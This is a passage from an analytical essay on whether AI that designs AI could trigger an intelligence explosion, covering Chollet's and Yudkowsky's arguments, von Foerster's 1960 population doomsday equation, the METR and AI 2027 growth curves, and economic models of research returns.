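To illustrate this, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, giving each a random importance and a random difficulty between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one at a time, each with 100 units of effort, and chose whichever remaining discoveries added up to the most importance. On average, the first researcher's discoveries had a total importance of 801, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

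Chollet calls this decline exponential, but the figures don't shrink by a constant factor. They drop by 61% from the first researcher to the second and by only 21% from the second to the third. The decline is also unsurprising because he gave the researchers a fixed stock of discoveries and let them take the best first. He says he had no data.

Chollet then imagines an AI that studies AI and uses each discovery to speed up its work. He assumes that each discovery is less valuable than the last by a fixed factor. The speed-up depends on the total value of the discoveries so far, which approaches a limit, so the AI ends up making ever more trivial discoveries at a constant rate. But as with McDermott's shrinking gains, the limit can be high. If each discovery is worth 1% less than the last, the total can reach about 100 times the value of the first. Chollet accepts that progress could look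 exponential for a while if there are enough big discoveries to make. His model therefore rules out endless growth, which Chalmers's argument doesn't require.

In arguing that progress is linear, Chollet wrote that no complex system in the real world grows by a constant factor in each period. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky calls this "refuted by a single glance at world GDP". Chollet's own example of investment also refutes it, because money that earns 5% a year grows more than elevenfold in 50 years.

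Even so, Yudkowsky and Chollet are partly talking about different things, since Yudkowsky is measuring output and Chollet is judging how much physicists have come to understand. If a quantity doubles every 15 years, the number of doublings rises linearly even though the quantity itself grows exponentially. Whether progress is linear therefore depends on the unit, and there is no agreed unit for understanding or intelligence.

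Chalmers's proof by induction would still work if growth were linear, but AI++ would arrive much later. If each machine gained 10% of the *human* level instead of 10% of its predecessor's, a hundredfold increase would take 990 generations, compared with 49. At one generation a year, AI++ would arrive in about a thousand years, not "soon after" AI+.

Growth of almost this kind can come from a feedback loop. A researcher on the blog of CITP, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, thinks it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after a long time *T* it will be roughly proportional to *T* log *T*. Going from *T* = 100 to *T* = 1,000 multiplies it by 15, where linear growth would multiply it by 10. In this model, more intelligent machines improve faster, but there is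 no explosion.

Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that science hasn't sped up in recent history. He blames human bureaucracies and expects that a single unified machine wouldn't have this problem. He may be right, but he gives no evidence that bureaucracy is the cause, and the shortage of easy discoveries would slow down a machine too.

### Would Chollet's arguments rule out human beings?

In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky argues that Chollet's own argument proves too much. Chollet had argued that if brains determined what people can achieve, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that had seemed unsolvable and take over the world. They don't, so he concluded that a superhuman AI wouldn't either. Yudkowsky answers that we could equally infer that no human can walk on the Moon, because the smartest chimpanzees haven't built rockets.

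The parallel is a good one because both arguments use small differences within a species to draw a conclusion about what a different kind of mind could do. Yudkowsky points out that even Einstein didn't have a brain 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than anyone else's. The same charge applies to Chollet's claim that a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them, since this would also suggest that people can't be much smarter than chimpanzees.

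Chollet could answer that the difference between humans and other apes is mostly due to civilisation. He writes in his essay that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". But chimpanzees also live in groups and have never built a civilisation, so something about human brains must have made one possible.

Yudkowsky also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from scratch by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed what people had learned about Go over centuries. No person could have done that alone, so we can't infer the limits of machines from the limits of human talent. But a program can play a game of Go in moments and the result is always clear, while no such quick test exists for a theory in medicine. AlphaGo Zero also improved only at playing Go, not at designing Go programs.

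The comparison with chimpanzees supports the claim that minds far more intelligent than ours are possible, but not that they will arrive quickly or that minds slightly more intelligent than ours will create them. Chimpanzees didn't design us, and our differences from them took millions of years to evolve.

### What is different about AI?

Whether these cases tell us anything about AI depends on whether what slowed them down would also slow down machines that design machines.

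| Case | Can people copy whoever does the improving? | What can they redesign? | Does the human brain limit the gain? | How long is a generation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teachers | No, each needs years of training | Teaching methods | Yes | Decades |
| Culture and science | No, only the written knowledge | Tools, methods and institutions | Yes for each person, less clearly for the whole | Decades for people, less for ideas |
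| Chip companies | No, only the chips and software | Chips, software and the organisation | Partly | About two years per doubling |
| AI that designs AI | Yes, given enough computers | Its own code and its successors | Not once machines do all the work | At least as long as training and testing take |

The best-supported difference between AI and these other cases is that AI can be copied. As Yudkowsky says, every new human has to start from scratch, because nobody can copy and paste knowledge into a brain. But Hanson notes in *Our Future* that all software has the advantages of digital minds, and people have copied spreadsheets by the million without starting an explosion. Copying gives a project more workers, but those workers still have to find improvements.

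AI is more like teaching than like Intel in that an AI could produce AIs, as teachers produce teachers, while a processor doesn't produce a chip company. Because it is software, an AI could also change its own code, whereas teachers can't rewire their own brains. But it is only an assertion that the AI would know which changes to make. Biologists can already edit human genes, but they don't know which edits would produce a genius.

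The term "recursive self-improvement" doesn't settle this either. Forethought uses it for any series of AI systems in which each helps to create a better one, even if people do almost all the work or the gains quickly fade.

The human brain clearly limits teaching, and it wouldn't limit a machine in the same way, which is a good reason to expect machines to get further than teachers have. But something else will limit machines, and we can't infer from teaching, companies or culture how far away that limit is, so this difference doesn't justify expecting machines to get a hundred times further.

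Computers don't need 25 years to produce a new generation, as humans do. But Yudkowsky's own guesses in MIRI's reply imply that progress would speed up much less than thinking or computing. He would expect progress to be perhaps 50 times faster if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, and at most five times faster if they instead had computers 1,000 times faster.

The assumption that generations will keep getting shorter is much harder to justify. Suppose a new machine takes two years of thinking and three months of experiments. Thinking 1,000 times faster cuts the total from 27 months to about three months and a day. After that, even faster thinking can save at most one more day.

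## Do extrapolated growth curves predict explosions that never came?

If each generation of machines does arrive sooner than the last, a formula can reach infinity on a specific date, as Solomonoff's speed explosion does after four years. In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of human population estimates, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

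### When does growth reach infinity?

One equation covers both the harmless and the explosive kind of growth:

dx/dt = *a*·*x*ᵖ

Here *x* is the quantity, dx/dt is the speed at which it grows, *a* is a constant, and *p* sets how strongly that speed depends on *x*.

If *p* = 1, the speed is proportional to *x*, so *x* grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. Its value at time *t* is *x*₀·e^(*at*), where *x*₀ is the starting value. *x* can become very large, but it is finite at every date.

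If *p* is greater than 1, the percentage itself rises as *x* rises. This is hyperbolic growth. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The date of infinity is easy to work out:

time left = 1 / ((*p* − 1) × current yearly growth rate)

With *p* = 2 and growth of 10% a year at the start, infinity is ten years away. A quantity that starts at 1 then develops like this:

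| Years from the start | Exponential (*p* = 1) | Hyperbolic (*p* = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | infinite |

Halfway to the date, the two curves are still close together. The date is also very sensitive to *p*. With the same starting growth rate of 10% a year, the curve reaches infinity in 100 years if *p* is 1.1, in 1,000 years if *p* is 1.01, and never if *p* is 1. Historical data are rarely good enough to distinguish a *p* of 1 from a *p* of 1.01.

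The computer scientist Ed Felten doubted that *p* is ever above 1 for anything real. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he wrote that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" grows faster than exponentially, and that he knew of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity in machine intelligence. He added, correctly, that even faster-than-exponential growth need not reach infinity. For example, if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of *x*, *x* outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date.

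The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments. He wrote that world output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that over longer periods almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially. Population once grew by 0.001% a year, then 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%, so its doubling time fell from about 69,000 years to about 70.

Christiano's examples refute Felten's general claim. They don't show that anything will reach infinity, and Christiano said that growth rates can't keep rising forever. He thought it more useful to ask whether growth could reach 10% or 100% a year before technology hits its limits, since most people would call growth that fast a singularity.

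### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot used population figures like Christiano's in a November 1960 paper in *Science*. They began by explaining that most populations level off because animals in a fixed space compete more for food as their numbers rise, which slows growth. They suggested that people might be an exception because they can communicate and form coalitions. A larger population would then be better at overcoming nature, and its growth rate would rise with its numbers.

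They assumed that the yearly growth rate is proportional to *N*^(1/*k*), where *N* is the population and *k* is a number to be found from the data. In the notation above, *p* is then 1 + 1/*k*, which is always more than 1. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and found that the best fit was

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the year. Since the exponent is nearly 1, the population in any year is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. On average the estimates were within about 7% of the curve.

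The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November. The date's stated error was plus or minus five and a half years, so the data couldn't single out a day. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The error of five and a half years measures only how far the estimates scatter around the curve, assuming that the curve is of the right kind and will continue to apply. Even then, the date is less certain than the error suggests. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the curve, reports that a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well if *k* is 1.17.

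"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" claims a good record for its population formula. It calculates that Charlemagne, with the evidence he could have had, would have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Run backwards, the formula gives a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, but the highest contemporary estimate the paper cites for the age of the universe is 24 billion years. The paper doesn't treat this as a problem, because the formula assumes that people communicate, and that assumption loses its meaning that far back. It therefore accepts that the formula holds only while its mechanism is at work.

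The formula gives these values for the middle of each year. The population figures for 1960 and 1970 come from FRED's *Population, Total for World*, and those for 2000 and 2020 come from *World Population (2024 and historical)* (2024). The last figure is a United Nations projection in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

| Year | Formula | Population | Population as a share of the formula |
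| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 107% |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 111% |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion | 88% |
| 2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 28% |
| 2026 | 479 billion | 8.3 billion | 2% |

For three decades, world population stayed ahead of the doomsday curve. Nautilus reports that the economist Javier Birchenall, looking back at the *Science* paper, found that hyperbolic growth predicted population better than the conventional projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. In 1987, Umpleby published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), population fell behind the curve around 1993, but Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has it still ahead in 1994.

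### What broke the trend?

The formula's failure showed up in the growth rate much earlier than in the size of the population. The formula sets the growth rate at 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the predicted explosion, which gives about 1.8% in 1970, 3.8% in 2000 and 15.5% in 2020. FRED's figures show growth of about 2.1% a year for most of the 1960s, falling to about 1.4% by 2000. Population was then only 12% below the curve, but it was growing at little more than a third of the rate the curve required.

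Falling birth rates explain most of this. Von Foerster and his co-authors assumed that the growth rate reflected the standard of living, so a more capable population would live better and therefore grow faster. That was reasonable for most of history, when more food meant that more children survived. But as people became richer in the twentieth century, they started having fewer children. SciTechDaily reports that the birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level.

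The formula would have failed even if people had wanted large families. If every woman had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by at most about 50% a year. The formula requires faster growth than that from late 2024.

A plain exponential would also have missed the fall in births, but its error would have been much smaller. Growth of 2.1% a year from 1970 would have produced 11.8 billion people by 2026, about 40% too many. The hyperbola is too high by a factor of almost 60, because a moderate error in the growth rate produces an enormous error in the total when a hyperbolic curve is close to the date at which it becomes infinite.

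Von Foerster may not have believed in his date. The paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for the previous two thousand years. Its last part proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism like a thermostat, that would roughly halve the birth rate. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that it was tongue-in-cheek. Von Foerster was a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Rocha thinks von Foerster's larger point was that extrapolating from past data fails for such systems because they adapt.

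Several readers wrote angry letters to *Science*, and von Foerster defended the mathematics in reply. The historian MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) describes how the paper became a sensation in newspapers around the world. It also reports, from von Foerster's files, that he once wrote a withering answer to a letter and learned only at the last moment that the letter was a joke.

If Rocha is right, the paper is closer to Gaunilo's island than to a failed prophecy. It uses a respectable method to reach a result nobody can accept, so that readers will look for the assumption to reject. The birth rate later halved, much as the paper recommended, though without a world authority to arrange it.

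### More people, more ideas

A fitted curve doesn't explain why growth sped up, but the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, and everybody can use an idea once somebody has had it, so technology improves faster when there are more people. Better technology then produces more food, which supports a larger population. If technology's growth rate is proportional to population, and population always expands to use up the extra food, then population's growth rate is proportional to its own size, which means *p* = 2, almost exactly what von Foerster had found.

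Kremer also tested the first link with evidence that didn't depend on the shape of the curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated groups of people who then had little or no contact for about ten thousand years. The Old World had the most land and so the most people, followed by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By about 1500 their levels of technology were in the same order, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Five places are a small sample, and they differed in much besides size, including which plants and animals people could domesticate.

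Kremer's explanation is also consistent with what happened after 1960. He allowed for people having fewer children once their income is high enough, which breaks the second link but not the first.

David Roodman revisited the curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He used world economic output instead of population, with estimates going back to 10,000 BCE, and added random shocks to the equation so that a plague or a boom could push growth off its path. His best fit reached infinity around 2047. He took this as a sign that an economy whose output feeds its own growth is unstable, not as a forecast of infinite wealth. He also showed that the same kind of model can end in a collapse if growth uses up natural resources.

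The predicted date of 2047 deserves even less trust than 2026 did. Estimates of world output in 5000 BCE are largely guesswork, mostly population estimates multiplied by a guess at what people lived on. As Christiano noted, output has grown about exponentially since 1950, so the best data show no rise in the growth rate. One could also treat Hanson's foraging, farming and industrial eras as three periods of steady exponential growth with quick changes between them, which fits the record roughly as well and doesn't predict infinite output.

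Birchenall found an earlier failure of the same kind. He calculated that someone in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the beginning of farming would have expected the population to reach today's level by the year 1000. It fell far short. A critic in the year 1000 could have concluded that growth does not accelerate, but that would also have been wrong, because growth sped up again and by the 1960s was faster than ever.

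### Kurzweil's chart of milestones

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used data that is much more subjective than population figures. He listed milestones, from the origin of life through the first cities to the personal computer, and plotted each as a point. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it took until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, because the gaps between milestones got shorter over time.

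Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that a chart like this would look the same whenever somebody drew it. Suppose people remember one important event from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 years ago, one from ten and one from last year. The gaps are 900, 90 and 9 years, which make a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. A historian in 1826 with the same habits of memory would have drawn the same line, ending in 1826.

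The choice of axes makes this worse. If a milestone happened 20 years ago, the next one on the list can't have come more than 20 years later, because that would be in the future. So long gaps can appear only at the old end of the chart.

Kurzweil expected people to say that he had picked his milestones to suit himself, so he plotted 15 lists compiled by others, including encyclopaedias and scientists, and got much the same line. That answers the charge, but the compilers were all modern and would probably list the telephone and the computer separately while treating thousands of years of stone tools as one item. Lists from 1700 and 1850 would be a better test.

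History may still be speeding up. A true hyperbola that reached infinity near the present would also produce Kurzweil's line. But the chart would look the same whether or not history is speeding up, so it isn't evidence either way. His date for the singularity, 2045, comes from a separate calculation of how much computing power people will be able to buy.

### The curve in *AI 2027*

Researchers now have a measure of AI progress that doesn't rely on anyone's memory of milestones. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each system's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace towards the end of that period.

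*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, came with a forecast that started from this trend. In some of its simulations the doublings stay the same length. In others each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up like the design times in Solomonoff's example. If the first doubling takes time *T*, all of them together take

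*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + ... = *T* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*T*.

The curve reaches infinity after ten times the first doubling time. This is hyperbolic growth with *p* at about 1.15 in the equation at the beginning, much lower than the population curve's 2 but still above 1.

If we apply the rule from January 2019 with a first doubling of seven months, the curve reaches infinity after 70 months, in November 2024. At that date the best systems still failed at many tasks that take a person a few hours. This example is an illustration, not a forecast that anyone made.

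A supporter of the curve has an easy answer, which is that the illustration starts too fast. Suppose instead that a four-month doubling began in January 2025. Infinity then falls in May 2028, and if the same curve applied to the past, the doubling time in January 2019 was about 11 months and not seven. So the 2024 result rules out one combination of starting date and starting speed and leaves others standing. The next table, also an illustration, follows the later combination and compares it with doublings that stay at four months:

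| Date | Horizon compared with January 2025, each doubling 10% shorter | The same, every doubling four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | 10 times | 8 times |
| January 2027 | 415 times | 64 times |
| January 2028 | 3.8 million times | 512 times |
| May 2028 | infinite | 1,024 times |

After a year the two rules differ by less than the uncertainty in most measurements of this kind, but two years later they differ by a factor of more than 7,000.

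The date of infinity is the same whether AI could handle tasks of a second or of a day in January 2025, because the starting horizon doesn't appear in the calculation. The starting horizon also matters little for finite targets. Under the shrinking rule, a thousandfold increase takes 26 months and a millionfold increase takes 35. So if a goal thought to require a thousandfold increase turned out to require a millionfold increase, AI systems would reach it only nine months later. With steady four-month doublings, the delay would be 40 months.

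One of the main complaints in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), by a physicist who writes as titotal, is that the forecast hardly responds to how capable AI is today, so its answer comes from the assumed shape of the curve and not from the data. The critique also found that the curve fitted METR's past measurements poorly once it included the speed-ups from AI assistance that the forecast assumed, and that a graph the forecasters had shown publicly did not match the curve in their model.

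Eli Lifland, who led the work on the forecast, replied for the team. He accepted several corrections and revised the model, but he kept the possibility of faster-than-exponential growth. The argument for it is better than the word "infinity" suggests, because people can carry out projects of almost any length by planning, keeping notes and correcting mistakes. A machine that did all of this as well as people would succeed at tasks of any length that people can manage, so it would have an infinite horizon with only finite intelligence.

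For comparison, an electric car travels an infinite distance per litre of petrol, but that is a result of the unit and doesn't mean the car can drive forever. Walsh (2016) makes the related point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it.

So an infinite horizon is possible, and if AI ever matches people at long projects, the horizon must at some stage grow faster than any exponential. But titotal is right that this doesn't support the particular curve. The doubling time could stay constant until systems handle month-long tasks and only then begin to shrink, or each doubling could be 2% shorter than the last. The argument about human planning doesn't favor a 2% reduction over a 10% one, yet with a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after almost 17 years at 2% and after three years and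 four months at 10%.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published a model that ties the doublings to effective compute, no longer to the calendar. Effective compute combines the computing power used to train a system with improvements in the software. Each doubling of the horizon may need a smaller increase in effective compute than the last, or a larger one. The new model put full automation of coding years later than *AI 2027* had. It can still produce an infinite horizon at a finite level of compute, but the date now depends on how quickly compute grows and software improves, which people can measure separately.

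### When does a missed date refute the mechanism?

Every hyperbolic growth curve, taken literally, proves too much, because it predicts an infinite quantity of something by a particular date. The equation must therefore stop holding before that date, but not necessarily soon. A curve that reaches infinity in 2047 might fail in 2030, or it might hold until 2046, by which time the world's output would have multiplied many times over.

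For that reason, the absurd end of the curve is a poor place to test von Foerster's formula. It could have been tested in 1975 or 1985 by checking whether the growth rate was still rising along with the population. It wasn't. Population has more than doubled since the 1960s, while its growth rate has fallen from about 2.1% to 0.83%. This is a bigger problem for the formula than a missed date, because it shows that the proposed mechanism, in which a larger population grows faster, is false as a law about population.

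Kremer's version holds up better because it separates the claim that better technology leads to more people from the claim that more people have more ideas. Falling birth rates show that the first claim isn't always true, but they aren't evidence for or against the second.

The same distinction applies to machines. If AI systems still fail at long projects after May 2028, but people are still doing most of the research that improves AI, then the loop in Good's argument has not yet closed, and the missed date refutes only the claim that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. It would be strong evidence against the mechanism if AI systems had done nearly all of that research for several years, with ample computing power, and progress had not sped up.

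Believers in an intelligence explosion can always say that machines are not yet doing enough of the research, so critics can fairly ask them to state beforehand how much would be enough and how soon afterwards a speed-up should appear. *AI 2027* deserves some credit because people can check its curve against new measurements every few months, whereas nobody now alive will be able to check Chalmers's "within centuries".

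The slowdown after 1960 may even suggest how an explosion could begin. *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, a Slate Star Codex essay recorded by SSC Podcast (2019), builds on a conversation with Christiano and describes itself as very speculative. It argues that growth accelerated for as long as wealth led to more people, who had more ideas and produced more wealth, and that the acceleration stopped when wealth no longer led to more births. If AI could do research, wealth would again lead to more ideas, because it would buy computers that could have them. Whether growth would then run away also depends on how much harder each new idea is to find.

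## Can improvement stay slow for centuries and then run away?

Ed Felten doubted that anything real grows faster than exponentially. He ended his next post on the CITP blog, in January 2018, by arguing that believers in the singularity have to explain, consistently with their other claims, "why the Singularity hasn't happened already". People have used tools to make better tools for thousands of years, so a believer has to explain why that loop never ran away and why a new one would.

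Felten meant to develop the challenge in his next post but seems never to have done so. A few days later he added a note saying he would answer readers' comments first. CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) is about chess ratings. *Singularity Skepticism 4* is about error rates and ends with a promise of a post on how different AI tasks are connected. The blog lists no later posts by Felten on the singularity.

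The challenge is difficult because the answer has to be consistent with the other claims a person makes. Someone who cites the whole history of technology as evidence that improvements lead to further improvements can't also say that this is new. A better answer is that each improvement has always led to others, but to too few for the process to sustain itself.

### Just below one and just above one

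In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, some of which split more atoms. Whether the reaction dies out or grows depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. After 1,000 generations, a million neutrons will have dwindled to about 43 if *k* is 0.99, but grown to about 21 billion if *k* is 1.01.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the first nuclear reactor to introduce the question of how strongly intelligence feeds back on itself. Enrico Fermi's team ran the reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, in a rackets court at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. A rod covered in cadmium absorbed neutrons and kept *k*, the average number of further fissions each fission caused, below 1. Each time the team pulled the rod out a little, the neutron level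 rose and then levelled off. Finally Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. With *k* at only 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

The levelling off matters for Felten's challenge because it means that feedback still has an effect below the threshold. If one stray neutron enters the pile in each generation, the level settles at 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 neutrons if *k* is 0.9, 100 if it is 0.99 and 1,000 if it is 0.999. Feedback multiplies the supply from outside, but the level stops rising unless that supply increases. Technology could have worked like this for centuries, with each invention making others easier while progress still depended on a supply of human effort.

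Yudkowsky argues that the feedback used to be weaker because people couldn't use the large gains from agriculture, science and computers to give themselves bigger brains, faster neurons or better mental wiring. An AI might be able to make the equivalent changes to itself. He says he isn't arguing by analogy with the nuclear pile, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. The pile only shows that a threshold can separate very different outcomes, and we still need a reason to think that research has such a threshold.

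### A model of research

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = θ · *L*^λ · *A*^φ

*A* is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. For AI, *A* can stand for software efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which would make *A* 700 times as high.

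*L* is the number of researchers, and θ (theta) sets the overall pace. λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.6 times as fast when λ is 0.7, but only 1.3 times as fast when it is 0.4. φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the next ones. When φ is 0.5, technology that is four times as advanced improves by only twice as much each year, so its percentage growth halves.

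With θ = 0.05 a year, φ = 0.5, and *A* and *L* both starting at 1, *A* reaches about 5 after 50 years if the number of researchers never changes. Its growth rate falls from 5% to 2.2% a year over that time.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains how this changes the equation. The amount of AI labour is the computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. With computing power fixed, we can therefore set *L* equal to *A*, and the equation becomes

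dA/dt = θ · *A*^(λ+φ).

If λ + φ is more than 1, growth is hyperbolic and *A* reaches infinity at a definite date. If the sum is less than 1, the percentage growth rate of *A* keeps falling.

| Years | People do the research (*L* stays at 1) | AI does the research, λ = 0.4 | AI does the research, λ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 9.3 | 32 |
| 75 | 8.3 | 24 | 1,024 |
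| 90 | 11 | 41 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 12 | 58 | infinite |

The column for human research doesn't depend on λ, because 1 to any power is 1. If a fixed number of people had done all past research, the record would look the same whether λ was 0.4 or 0.7. So someone who expects an intelligence explosion can answer Felten without special pleading, because the same equation held all along and predicts slow improvement in the past as long as better technology doesn't produce more researchers.

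The change can also come late. Suppose people do the research for 200 years, by which time *A* is 36 and its growth has slowed to 0.8% a year. Then AI takes over the research, with *L* equal to *A*. If λ is 0.7, growth jumps to about 10% a year and keeps rising, and *A* reaches infinity 49 years later. If λ is 0.4, growth jumps to 3.5% a year and then slowly declines, and *A* is about 180 after 50 years.

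Progress speeds up sharply in both cases, so a sudden speed-up wouldn't prove that an explosion had begun, since it could just be the one-off effect of adding many researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. If nothing else limited them, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 126 times as fast if λ is 0.7 and 16 times as fast if it is 0.4. What happens after that depends on whether growth keeps rising.

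### Do harder discoveries rule out an explosion?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easy fish go first, and each new catch takes longer. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields dropped by 15%. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same trouble because the easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research.

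He is probably right about the pond, but the model already allows for it. φ is below 1 in every column of the table, so discoveries get harder in the explosive case too. *A* still runs away because the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

We therefore need to compare how much harder discoveries get with how much extra research each one makes possible. Chan and colleagues call the relevant number the returns to research effort, or *r*. In the equation above it is λ/(1 − φ), which is 1.4 when λ is 0.7 and 0.8 when λ is 0.4. Doubling research effort is enough to keep technology growing at its old pace through *r* more doublings. When AI does the research, each doubling of technology also doubles the effort. If *r* is above 1, that is more than enough to keep up the pace, so progress accelerates.

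Thorstad's own figures allow a rough estimate of *r* for computer chips. He reports that research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, but Moore's law held because companies spent correspondingly more on research. An eighteen-fold increase in effort is about 4.2 doublings. Transistor counts doubled every two years, or about 21.5 times over the period. So *r* was around 5, far above the threshold.

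Thorstad correctly presents Moore's law as a prime example of falling research productivity. But people and money supplied the research effort, and the figures also suggest that progress would have accelerated if better chips had supplied it instead.

This doesn't make an explosion likely. Transistors aren't intelligence, and *r* for chips may be nothing like *r* for AI. Thorstad can also reply that *r* won't stay the same as the easy improvements run out. In the explosive column of the table, a fall in φ from 0.5 to 0.2 would be enough to prevent the explosion, since λ + φ would then be 0.9, which is below 1. Returns for chips stayed high for four decades, although Thorstad notes that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade and that most of the others think it already has.

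### What chess ratings measure

Felten expected weak feedback for a different reason. He plotted the ratings of chess programs from the 1980s on and got a nearly straight line, although computing power and the quality of algorithms had both grown exponentially. He suspected that machine design follows the same pattern, with returns too weak for an explosion.

Thorstad makes the same argument with more data. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. In all five, computing power grew exponentially but performance grew only linearly. He adds that if intelligence had grown as fast as the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

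Some of Felten's readers objected that a linear rise in chess ratings is an exponential rise in quality. Whether it is depends on the unit used to measure quality, as with Chollet's view of science. Under Elo, the usual rating system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64%. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds, as Forethought points out.

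Felten's conclusion follows only if each extra rating point improves design by the same amount. If each point instead improves design by the same *percentage*, the feedback could be strong enough for an explosion. We can't learn which is true from chess, because people design the programs, and one program's rating has no effect on the next program.

Thorstad asks his opponents for a measure of intelligence that has risen exponentially, and says nobody has produced one. METR's time horizon, published the year after his article, is a candidate. It measures the length of task that AI can complete, which has doubled every few months. But Forethought compares it to the average time a machine runs before it breaks down. A system could go a long time between mistakes, which is useful, and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

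The same problem of units affects Felten's last post. He assumes that a right answer has a fixed value, so once AI makes fewer mistakes than people, most of the possible gain arrives quickly and growth then fades. If people are wrong 1% of the time, even a perfect machine can be right only about 1% more often. But research often takes many steps that must all be right. A project of 100 such steps succeeds 37% of the time if the error rate per step is 1%, and 90% of the time if it is 0.1%. Felten allows that a better solution to one task might make others more effective, so he may well have agreed with this.

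### Measurements of the feedback

For AI itself, Chan and colleagues report estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three areas of AI research and got central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold. If *r* stayed that high after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Tom Davidson of Forethought is one of Chan's co-authors, and their paper agrees with Forethought's earlier conclusion that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

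The paper acknowledges that the data are limited and the models simplified. Estimating *r* from past progress is also a problem, because computing power grew enormously while researchers were making these discoveries, and Cunningham and colleagues note that progress in algorithms has depended on that growth. If some of the progress that the estimates credit to extra researchers came from extra computers, the true *r* is lower.

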